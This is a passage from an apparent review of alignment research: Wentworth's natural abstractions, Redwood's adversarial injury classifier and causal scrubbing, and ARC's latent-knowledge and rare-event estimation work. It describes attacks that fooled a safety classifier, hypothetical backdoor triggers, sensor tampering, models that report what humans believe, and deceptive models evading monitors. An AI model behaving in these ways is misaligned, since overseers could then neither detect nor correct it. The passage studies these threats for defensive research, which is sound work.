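This made Wentworth's programme broader than MIRI's. *The Plan* (2021) criticises MIRI for studying agents that prove theorems about their successors, a setup poorly suited to understanding a bacterium. Wentworth wanted a general theory of agents that he could check against biology and economics as well as AI.

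### The telephone theorem

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line. Let X₀ be the original message and Xₜ what the t-th player hears, which depends only on what the previous player said. Mutual information, written I, measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. It can only fall along the line:

I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that never rises and cannot drop below zero must settle at some level. From then on, the players pass on whatever is left almost perfectly. More precisely, let fₜ be the best probabilistic guess about the original message, given what the t-th player heard. By the theorem, fₜ converges as t grows.

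Suppose the message is two random bits. Players always copy the first correctly but flip the second 10% of the time. The first player receives roughly 1.53 bits of information about the original, and the tenth receives roughly 1.01. Far down the line, only the first bit survives. Energy in the gas is like the first bit, because collisions conserve it and scramble nearly everything else.

The theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is small. If players copied a whole encyclopedia perfectly, the "summary" would be the encyclopedia.

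### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell replaced long chains with a few parts of a system. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
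- Redundancy: each observation alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

For example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately. The share of heads in a batch estimates the bias p with a standard error of

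√(p(1 − p)/1000) ≤ √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.016

Each batch therefore determines the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points, and the two estimates will nearly agree. The bias is approximately a natural latent over the two batches, but not over the 2,000 separate flips, since a single flip gives very little information about it. Whether a variable is a natural latent thus depends on how one divides the data.

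These conditions matter because they guarantee a kind of translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, and that Bob's latent also makes X₁ and X₂ independent. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. Alice's latent can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always match. Given Bob's latent, the two results are also independent. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value once Bob's is known.

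The converse holds too. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, because conditioning on either one makes the two independent. Alice's latent can be a function of each only if it is redundant. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, she can be sure that Bob's model contains her concept only when that concept is a natural latent.

Both results tolerate small errors. As an example, Wentworth and Lorell calculated the uncertainty about whether the first batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

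### Five years of plans

Wentworth has published an edition of "The Plan" every year since 2021, which makes his forecasts unusually easy to check:

| Edition | What he expected or aimed at | What he reported later |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than even odds that the plan would work in time; efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions in the first half of 2022; a workable paradigm in about five years | 2022: the algorithms "basically didn't happen", but a paradigm was taking shape |
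| 2022 | A 40% chance that the field would converge within one to two years on decoding networks' internal language; algorithms based on a new proof about the form of abstractions | 2023: the proof was wrong. 2024: he had largely given up hope of a shared paradigm soon |
| 2023 | Understanding abstraction well enough for reliable interpretability, then retargeting the search | 2024: natural latents could handle approximation, but an attempt to apply them had failed; he put the chance of a good outcome below 50% |
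| 2024 | Becoming three to four times as productive, which he and Lorell thought they needed to be on track; getting feedback from a new project on image generators | 2025: some further work on natural latents, but the main task was now to find the theory's "next foothold" |
| 2025 | Finding that foothold by studying physical systems and trained networks | Next edition due around the end of 2026 |

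Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor that was meant to let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, hoping these would match human concepts better than existing controls did. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from it that they called the project a major mistake. An earlier experiment on a small network for handwritten digits had seemed to go well. Wentworth later said that the two had been about equally successful, but that he had set a higher standard for the editor, which had to move one person's head rather than just move anything in a natural way.

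In *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), John Wentworth wrote that theory was progressing faster than he had expected and practice slightly slower. He said this can be a sign that theory is losing touch with reality, but that the gap was too small to worry him yet. Three years later he had more theorems but reported no practical tool, so there is now more reason to worry.

### The 2023 review and the replies

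Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the agenda in 2023, after checking their understanding with Wentworth. They wrote out the first full proof of the telephone theorem, about a year and a half after he had published a sketch. They also wrote out the first full proof of his extension of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. The extension shows that if a small summary captures everything a large, sparsely connected system reveals about its parameters, most of the system follows a mathematically simple type of distribution. Wentworth had hoped to prove that natural abstractions lead to such distributions, but that proof failed, and he told the reviewers there was an 80% chance that the claim was false.

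Other claims had only rough sketches behind them. No theorem showed that the summaries are small, that they form a roughly discrete set, or that different minds learn them. Wentworth had said that the core theory was 80% settled, and the reviewers disagreed. They found several gaps between the theorems and any use:

- The theorems concern what information a variable contains and ignore how a mind encodes it. An encrypted message can contain all the information in the original and still be useless without the key. Two minds could share an abstraction in this sense with no practical way to translate between them.
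- The results depend on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a wall, each one's position reveals the side. But physicists can also describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, and the distance says nothing about the side.
- The telephone theorem describes an infinite limit. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy, and most useful concepts are like the gear's speed.
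- Nobody had run a major experiment, although Wentworth had developed the theory largely to make experiments possible.

Wentworth agreed with the reviewers about encoding and infinite limits, and conceded that he had claimed too much about small summaries because he was overexcited. He defended his informal style by arguing that making definitions precise is wasted effort until one knows which definitions are right. He answered the objection about the choice of variables by saying that physical influences are local, which strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. The reviewers were not convinced, since describing particles by their centre of mass is also reasonable physics. A reader raised the number three as another difficult case. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but none of them alone contains any information about that number.

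The 2025 paper includes full proofs, and its theorems address the complaint about infinite limits by covering finite systems with explicit error bounds. The encoding problem remains because Bob's latent can determine Alice's even when no one can compute one from the other. The paper also assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations in the same way and make the same predictions, and it gives only informal arguments that natural latents exist in real systems such as gases. The open problems in Wentworth's 2025 update include representation and how to derive the laws that connect high-level variables.

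Some commenters on that update thought the whole approach was too simple. One compared Wentworth to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon accused of leaping from a few examples to general principles, and recommended studying particular words in detail first. Another thought that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy. One of the 2023 reviewers later said that researchers discussed natural abstractions much less than when the review came out. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the agenda full time. The entry includes related work by others, such as Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, "condensation".

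### Do networks learn the same concepts?

The best-known outside evidence comes from Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. They argued that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind their data. They measured the similarity of two networks' representations by giving both networks the same items, listing each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network's activations, and checking how much the lists overlapped. More capable vision networks had representations more similar to each other's. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision networks, even though they had learned from text alone. But the overlap between language and vision reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open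 whether that counts as strong similarity.

Other experiments found differences between similarly trained networks. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same task, changing only the random elements of the last stage of training. The copies did almost equally well on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy on one type of unusual sentence ranged from 0% to 66%. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Neel Nanda found that small networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, could still learn different representations of a mathematical task.

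This evidence on whether minds converge covers a narrow range of minds. Most of these networks have similar designs and learned from text and pictures that people chose, so they may share human concepts because they copied them. The chess program AlphaZero is a better test, since it learned only by playing against itself. Researchers using linear probes still found many human chess concepts in its activations. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human games, and four grandmasters got better at solving related positions after studying examples. This suggests that people can learn at least some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts. Chess is still a limited test, though, because it is much simpler than the real world and people invented its rules.

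Nobody has shown that the features shared by similar representations are natural latents, so the similarity is not evidence for Wentworth's mathematics. It is also little evidence as to whether the world permits compact summaries. The best evidence that it does comes from physics, but some critics dispute even that. They argue that deriving thermodynamics from the motion of molecules requires an observer to choose which microscopic states to group together, and that other observers might choose differently. This objection seems weaker for gases, where chaos limits the choice, than for concepts like love or humour, which may depend on how human minds are built.

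Even a shared concept may not be precise enough for alignment. One commenter on the 2022 update argued that an AI might learn the concept "tree" well while its safety depended on borderline cases, such as whether a palm counts as one. Wentworth replied that concepts are clusters of similar things and, unlike definitions, don't have sharp boundaries. The commenter answered that the edges of a cluster shift with the training data, and that a powerful AI's decisions are most likely to go wrong at those edges.

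## Redwood Research's adversarial training and causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in Berkeley, California, in 2021, also had trouble with borderline cases in its first project, where the concept was physical injury. Redwood wanted a system that would continue stories and, as far as anyone could tell, never describe a character getting hurt.

Christiano proposed the project as practice for the harder problem of preventing catastrophes from powerful AI systems. RLHF improves a model's average behaviour, but a powerful system might do irreparable damage with a single bad action, perhaps in a situation too rare to come up in training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) assumed that people could recognise a catastrophic output by inspecting it closely, but that they could inspect only tens of thousands of outputs during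 training, not the hundreds of millions that a system might produce in use. In the experiment, injuries stood in for catastrophes, and paid contractors inspected the outputs.

### The injury classifier

The system had two parts. A generator, a language model trained further on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator wrote another.

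A filter that rejects almost everything is safe but ruins the stories, so Ziegler and colleagues looked for the strictest threshold at which people liked the filtered continuations almost as much as unfiltered ones. The final classifier rejected any sentence to which it assigned more than a 0.18% chance of injury, and this threshold also excluded about a quarter of harmless snippets. The filtered continuations still won 49.4% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

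Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training it on them. Redwood did this in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote snippets that described an injury but that the classifier rated as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that also fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a special tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, and clicking on a word brought up replacements, sorted by how much they lowered the score.

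The rounds produced 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. The team also labelled 100,033 random snippets to measure ordinary performance, and 2,447 of these contained an injury.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in random snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
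| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The filter's threshold was so strict that it missed very few injuries even before adversarial training. Two misses are too few to show a small improvement, since the true miss rate could easily be three times higher or several times lower. Adversarial training did double the time a determined person needed to fool the classifier.

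The remaining failures also seemed a little less blatant. In the worst of ten examples that fooled the original classifier, one character tells another to look at his hand because "It's your only one!" In the worst of ten that fooled the final version, a woman in the afterlife sees her father beside her, which implies that he has died too. But a single researcher rated these examples, and there were only ten per classifier.

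### From announcement to postmortem

In an upbeat announcement in May 2022, Redwood called the work progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while waiting for a chance to pursue other goals. Redwood also stressed the strength of the attack tool. A contractor using it needed 13 minutes to find one failure, at a cost of about $8, while finding one by labelling random snippets would cost about $10,000.

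One reader objected that the thousandfold time saving came from comparing a deliberate search with random sampling. Redwood agreed and timed contractors who searched without the tool. They took 20 minutes to find a failure, so the tool had cut the time by only about a third, and nearly all of the saving came from having people look for failures on purpose. Another reader had hoped that the project would make failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, and thought that the first doubling in difficulty was probably the easiest to achieve.

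Redwood Research's tone changed in September 2022 with *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team wrote that they "fell well short" of their aim and regretted giving a misleading impression of what they had accomplished. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random inputs nor removed the worst failures. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one team member constructed a continuation that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and went on with nonsense about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

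The postmortem offered several explanations:

- **The training examples were too mild.** Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so they wrote borderline cases. A typical one only hinted that somebody had slit a throat the day before. The classifier had no blatant failures to learn from.
- **The team rarely updated the classifier.** They did so only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. The classifier could then learn to recognise the style of the attacks without getting better at recognising injuries.
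- **The classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.** With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still called more than 99% of the held-out examples made with the tool harmless.
- **The task tested comprehension.** A classifier that doesn't understand that a sentence implies an injury will let it through even if it is "trying its best". A larger model would do better without teaching anyone much about alignment.

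Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain in robustness came from the classifier recognising the attacks' style. That would undermine the project's main positive result, the doubled search times. The choice of task seems the most serious mistake, since even a perfectly executed version would have measured mostly reading comprehension. The catastrophes that worried Redwood, such as an AI breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false data, require skill, and a system capable of causing one can avoid it by not acting. Redwood suggested a closer analogue, in which only vividly described injuries would count as failures and the generator itself would have to learn to avoid them. A model too weak to write such descriptions would almost never fail.

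Because the project had so many avoidable errors, the team did not think they had shown that adversarial training fails. They moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised them, later said that they had stopped after several months of disappointing progress and should have been able to make that decision within one or two. He blamed part of the delay on unfamiliarity with earlier research.

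Adversarial training also has a more basic limit, which Redwood had hoped to overcome. Someone has to produce the input that makes a model misbehave. Suppose a model will turn on its operators once it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to show that the year is 2030. An adversary might work out that this would happen but could not forge the blockchain. In "relaxed" adversarial training, the adversary would only have to describe such an input. Redwood worked on the theory of this for a while without running any models, but the work did not lead to a working method.

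### Testing explanations by replacing activations

By late 2022, much of Redwood's work was in mechanistic interpretability. Its best-known paper explained how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The explanation involved 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. But it was hard to judge how good such explanations were. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a way to measure this.

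An explanation specifies which activations matter for a behaviour and what information they carry. Causal scrubbing turns this into a prediction about which activations researchers can replace without changing the behaviour. If an activation is irrelevant, replacing it with its value from a random other input should not change the behaviour. If it matters only because it records whether a sentence is a question, researchers should be able to replace its value on one question with its value on any other. Researchers make all these replacements and measure how much of the network's performance remains. They use values from real inputs because setting an activation to zero, a common alternative, can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation.

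The score is the fraction of performance recovered. Performance here means loss, a measure of how bad the network's predictions are. Suppose the loss is 1.0 for the intact network and 5.0 for a random reference, in which its outputs come from unrelated inputs. If the loss is 2.0 after scrubbing, the explanation recovers

(5.0 − 2.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.75, or 75%

A score can also be negative if the scrubbed network does worse than the random reference. For example, the explanation would score −25% if scrubbing raised the loss to 6.0.

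Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applied the method to two small networks. One was a language model that could do induction, or continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and "Harry" comes up again, such a model predicts "Potter". In the standard explanation, an attention head in an early layer records, at each word, the word before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the word that followed "Harry" last time and copies it.

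The other network classified sequences of brackets as matched or unmatched. A simple procedure checks that a sequence has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones as you read from left to right. The sequence "())(" passes the first check but fails the second.

Redwood used the scores to refine its explanations of both networks. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled also applying the method to various explanations that people had given over the years, and said that the numbers were "pretty unimpressive". Redwood had believed that some of these explanations were good and was shocked by the scores. Causal scrubbing's most valuable result was probably showing researchers how much was missing from explanations they had found convincing.

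A high score is much less informative than a low one. If every activation counts as important under an explanation, none can be replaced, so the explanation scores 100% without explaining anything. Researchers therefore have to consider how specific an explanation is as well as its score.

Averaging the loss can also hide errors in an explanation. For example, an explanation might overlook a component that lowers the loss by 1 on half the inputs and raises it by 1 on the other half. Scrubbing the component leaves the average loss unchanged, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though the component affects every prediction.

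The result also depends on the choice of inputs. If every question in the test data is short, the explanation that an activation detects questions will pass even if the activation detects short sentences instead.

Even a genuine score of 90% can be misleading. In the example above, a much smaller network with a loss of 1.4 would recover 90% of the larger network's performance. An explanation with the same score might cover only what the smaller network can do and miss whatever makes the larger one more capable.

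Other researchers have worked on some of these problems. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for unnecessary parts in published circuits, the sub-networks that supposedly perform a task. For two circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network, and ARC has looked for a formal definition of an explanation. But most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations rather than agreed standards, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024).

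### The outside critique

In March 2023, the anonymous essay *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* argued that Redwood had produced too little for the funding it received. Its writers included one senior and one junior AI safety researcher, who thought signing it would be professionally unwise. They counted about $21 million in grants, a third of it for running a shared office. They also criticised Redwood's lack of experienced machine-learning researchers, its close personal ties to its main funder (Open Philanthropy), and a work culture in which many staff burned out.

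The critics put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times CHAI's, a figure that seems to include funding for the office. Redwood spent about $6.6 million a year on its own operations and research, a little over twice CHAI's roughly $3 million. The critics also acknowledged that the two had similar numbers of people working on alignment.

They called the injury project's failure "wholly unsurprising". For almost a decade, hundreds of researchers had tried to make image classifiers robust, and the best ones still got fewer than half of the pictures right on a standard test in which attackers could make only barely visible changes. Redwood's attackers were less restricted, since they could write anything.

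Steinhardt answered that one can tell such a story about any ambitious project that fails. He said people had also advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected them to fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but executed it badly. The critics replied that they did not object to the problem either, but wished the team had read more and brought a new idea to it. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, said the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting. Steinhardt's argument defends the original decision well, but his account of the time lost afterwards supports the critics on execution.

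Thomas conceded more about management. He thought Redwood's worst mistake had been to grow too quickly, and said two people at Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times. The critics had been most impressed by the GPT-2 paper, but he considered causal scrubbing substantially more important.

### What its leaders think now

Shlegeris and Greenblatt are harsher about the interpretability work than the critics were. Looking back, they agreed that the right choice for Redwood was to "not do interpretability". Shlegeris wishes they had spent the time thinking about how quickly AI might advance and what a realistic safety plan would need, which he believes would have led them to their current work sooner. Nobody can check that, and people who have changed direction have some reason to think they should have done it earlier. He also suggested a more modest way to do interpretability,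 in which researchers report whatever interesting things they see, like biologists with the first microscope.

Some of their pessimism comes from research Greenblatt never published. He studied how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this task because it accounts for a relatively large part of a model's loss, not because it looked easy to explain. He split each prediction into the effects of single words, then of pairs and larger combinations, and read an enormous number of examples. He found a mess of small heuristics, some partly cancelling others, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's behaviour other than training another model.

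Greenblatt concluded that interpretability researchers pick behaviours that are easy to explain, then look for mechanisms that are easy to understand, often without asking how much of the behaviour those mechanisms account for. Even when an experiment shows that one mechanism contributes to a behaviour, many others may contribute too. His evidence comes from small models, but he suspects that larger ones are mostly no easier to understand.

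The most lasting part of causal scrubbing is the question of what share of a model's performance an explanation accounts for. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders, a later approach to interpretability, routinely report how much of a model's performance remains when they replace its activations with their reconstruction. Redwood moved on to AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, often by having a weaker but more trusted model check their output.

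## Eliciting latent knowledge and ARC's heuristic explanations

Redwood used causal scrubbing to test explanations that researchers had worked out by hand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, wants computers to find the explanations, in a mathematical language that nobody would need to read. ARC came to this goal through the problem of how to get an AI system to report what it knows, which iterated amplification had left open.

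### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given plan. Another part searches for plans after which the camera still shows the diamond. Some of these plans stop thieves, but others put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and leave the vault open. To predict the picture, the predictor has to keep track of the photograph, and it probably keeps track of the real diamond too. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a model uses internally but does not necessarily report.

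The obvious remedy is to add another component, the reporter, and train it to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's activations, using cases where the engineers know the answer. But two different reporters would get all of these cases right. The direct translator bases its answer on the information about the diamond in the predictor's activations. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer.

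| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard system stops a thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph in front of the camera | No | Yes | Yes |

The two reporters disagree only in the last case. If engineers leave such cases out of the training data, training can't distinguish the reporters. If they include them, the photograph fools the engineers, who then train the reporter to repeat their mistake. The blog Astral Codex Ten made the same point about a chatbot. Even if its trainers' example answers are all correct, training on them doesn't favor telling the truth over telling people what they believe is true.

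A linear probe trained on the same labels has the same problem. For this reason, contrast-consistent search, a later method, looks for truth in activations without using labels.

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC's work on the problem was mostly theoretical. Its researchers rejected a training strategy once they could describe a plausible way it would eventually fail. One strategy was to reward simple reporters, in the hope that translating what the predictor knows is simpler than modelling a person. This fails if the predictor represents the world so differently from people that translating is more complicated than modelling a person. Another strategy was to give people AI assistants so that they could label harder cases correctly. But the reporter could then simulate a person with assistants, and it would still be wrong whenever the tampering fooled all of them.

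Looking for counterexamples to each strategy let ARC consider many ideas quickly without running experiments. ARC acknowledged that this method may miss strategies that depend on how real networks happen to be structured. A counterexample shows that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, but it does not show how often the strategy would fail in practice. This suits a group looking for a method that works in the worst case, but it makes ARC's rejections weak evidence against using any of these strategies on today's models.

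In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that could handle every counterexample described so far. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as ARC needed a new counterexample to break it. ARC received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, near the bottom of the offered range.

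The contest produced new ideas but no solution, and ARC had not promised one. When ARC released the 2021 report, it described the main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems difficult and important. By that standard the report succeeded, and many later researchers adopted its terms.

### From honest answers to explanations

In late 2022 ARC stopped looking for a training method that would produce the direct translator and began looking for a way to tell whether the camera shows the diamond for the usual reason. ARC later said it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report.

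In the new approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers would first find an explanation of why the predicted picture shows a diamond on the training data, namely that the diamond is in the vault and light from it reaches the lens. For each new plan, they would check whether this explanation still accounts for the picture. If the picture depends on a photograph instead, the system raises an alarm. Researchers don't have to know beforehand what tampering looks like or label cases that might fool them. But a harmless change, such as a new lens, could also set off the alarm, so the method needs a way to distinguish harmless changes from tampering.

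ARC's approach also needs a definition of an explanation. Requiring a mathematical proof would be too strict, because nobody can prove much about a large network, so ARC turned to the way mathematicians estimate things they cannot prove. For example, about 1 in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If two numbers that differ by 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about 1 of every 191 pairs. Applying the same reasoning to larger and larger numbers suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Most mathematicians believe this, but nobody has proved it.

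The estimate of 1 in 191 is slightly wrong, because the two numbers are either both odd or both even. Correcting for this and for similar effects of division by 3, 5 and so on gives about 1 in 145. ARC calls the starting point the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to connect them. Each reason improves the estimate, and a list of such reasons is a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can turn out to be wrong. ARC wanted a formal version of this reasoning that would apply to neural networks, and in 2022 it called this open problem central to its approach.

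The plan also relies on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, that every surprising pattern has a reason behind it. If a network could behave badly for no reason, no explanation could reveal that behavior.

Researchers outside ARC tested anomaly detection without waiting for the theory. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues, working with the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Given one such error and one normal answer, their detector rated the error as more unusual 94% of the time, though some of that success may be due to the difference in the prompts themselves. In 2024 EleutherAI tried detectors based on how a network's components affect its output. None consistently did better than simpler detectors that used only activations. These results suggest that detecting unusual processing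 is often possible, but they do not test ARC's version, which requires explanations that no one yet knows how to produce.

### Estimating the chance of a disaster

Anomaly detection depends on the idea of an event happening "for the usual reason", which is hard to define. In 2024 ARC began to work on a question with a numerical answer, how likely a model is to do something catastrophic, and called this low probability estimation. To define a catastrophe, ARC sometimes assumed a weaker but trusted model that could take as long as it needed to examine each action.

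Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million, independently of the others. The chance of catastrophe is

(10^−6)³ = 10^−18

Finding a single catastrophe by running the model on random inputs would take about 10^18 trials, or about 32 years at a billion trials a second. If each condition could be tested separately, each would occur about once in every million trials, so a few million trials would give a rough estimate of all three probabilities. With 100 million trials per condition, each estimate would typically be within about 10% of the true value.

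Multiplying the three estimates relies on the presumption of independence. If the second and third conditions always accompany the first, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product. A model waiting for a good opportunity to act could easily link the conditions, so the estimate is safe to rely on only if the explanation includes that link.

ARC tried low probability estimation, which means estimating how likely a model is to produce a rare output, on small language models. According to ARC, its method based on heuristic explanations beat naive sampling but not methods that search for inputs that produce the rare output. Such a search can fail in theory, for example when finding the input is as hard as breaking a code. The experiment was still a useful warning, because companies already search for bad inputs, which makes search the relevant baseline.

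### Matching the performance of sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more definite target, the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that for any network design and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" method can estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling can, averaged over random networks of that design. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, admits in a mid-2026 account published by ARC that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. His working rule is never to assume that the behaviour one hasn't seen resembles the behaviour one has seen, whether of the whole model or of any part of it. (Testing the three conditions by sampling, as above, would break this rule.)

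In Winer's example, the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2^30, roughly a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone tests 100 random numbers and finds that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1, the sampling estimate is 20/100, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimate is instead based on the presumption that the scores are like independent coin flips, so the untested numbers count as zero. That estimate is 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002. If the presumption is right, the true average is typically within 0.00003 of zero, and the second estimate is far better. If it is wrong, the second estimate could be terrible, but ARC is betting that someone could then find an argument that explains the pattern and corrects the estimate.

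The principle has produced its best results on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The calculation is easy for one unit. Suppose its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from ten thousand samples would give a typical error of about 0.006.

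In later layers, the inputs no longer follow an exact bell curve. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe the difference with cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of the network's inputs and uses the network's actual weights to update the cumulants layer by layer. Tracking more orders gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

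For a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε², as long as the number of layers is fixed and the required error is small enough. The proof covers units whose output is a polynomial function of their input. In experiments on networks with ordinary units, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the algorithms beat sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the events became rarer, as low probability estimation requires.

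This is ARC's strongest technical result so far, but it has two large limitations. The networks have random weights, so they have learned nothing and contain no deception to find. The method also becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, suitably scaled, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. With n = 256 and K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 multiplies this conjectured bound by 512.

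### The estimation challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to beat these algorithms. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate their average outputs within a fixed amount of computation. They may use sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid it entirely. ARC hopes to start with random networks, as the contest does, and then adapt its methods to each step of training. It said that even the first stage was incomplete.

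The first main phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a participant's survey, written with help from a language model and not checked by the organisers. It reports that leading entries fed the network carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones, and skipped units that were never active. It also reports that one team cut the last-layer error of ARC's cumulant method by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of a good sampling method on the same networks.

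For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like ARC's could compete. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the ratio in Wu and colleagues' main experiment. The change seems to have helped. *Everything we tried* reports that a one-person team, 504aldo, ranked about 10th on the interim leaderboard with a cumulant method. Submissions were due by 17 October 2026, and the winners were to be announced in mid-November.

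The first phase doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since a better mechanistic method may exist that no one has found. But many motivated people looked for one over several weeks, with help from AI systems, and sampling still did better. That result should lower confidence that such methods are easy to find, at least for deep and narrow networks. Large language models are closer to the favourable case, since GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. They are also trained, which is a much bigger difference.

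### Matolcsi's objections and the replies

David Matolcsi, who had earlier criticised infra-Bayesianism, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He left very sceptical of its main plan and wrote a series of posts about the obstacles, which ARC announced on its own blog. While at ARC, he offered to write up the plan for the public but never managed to describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. His posts predate most of the work on matching sampling.

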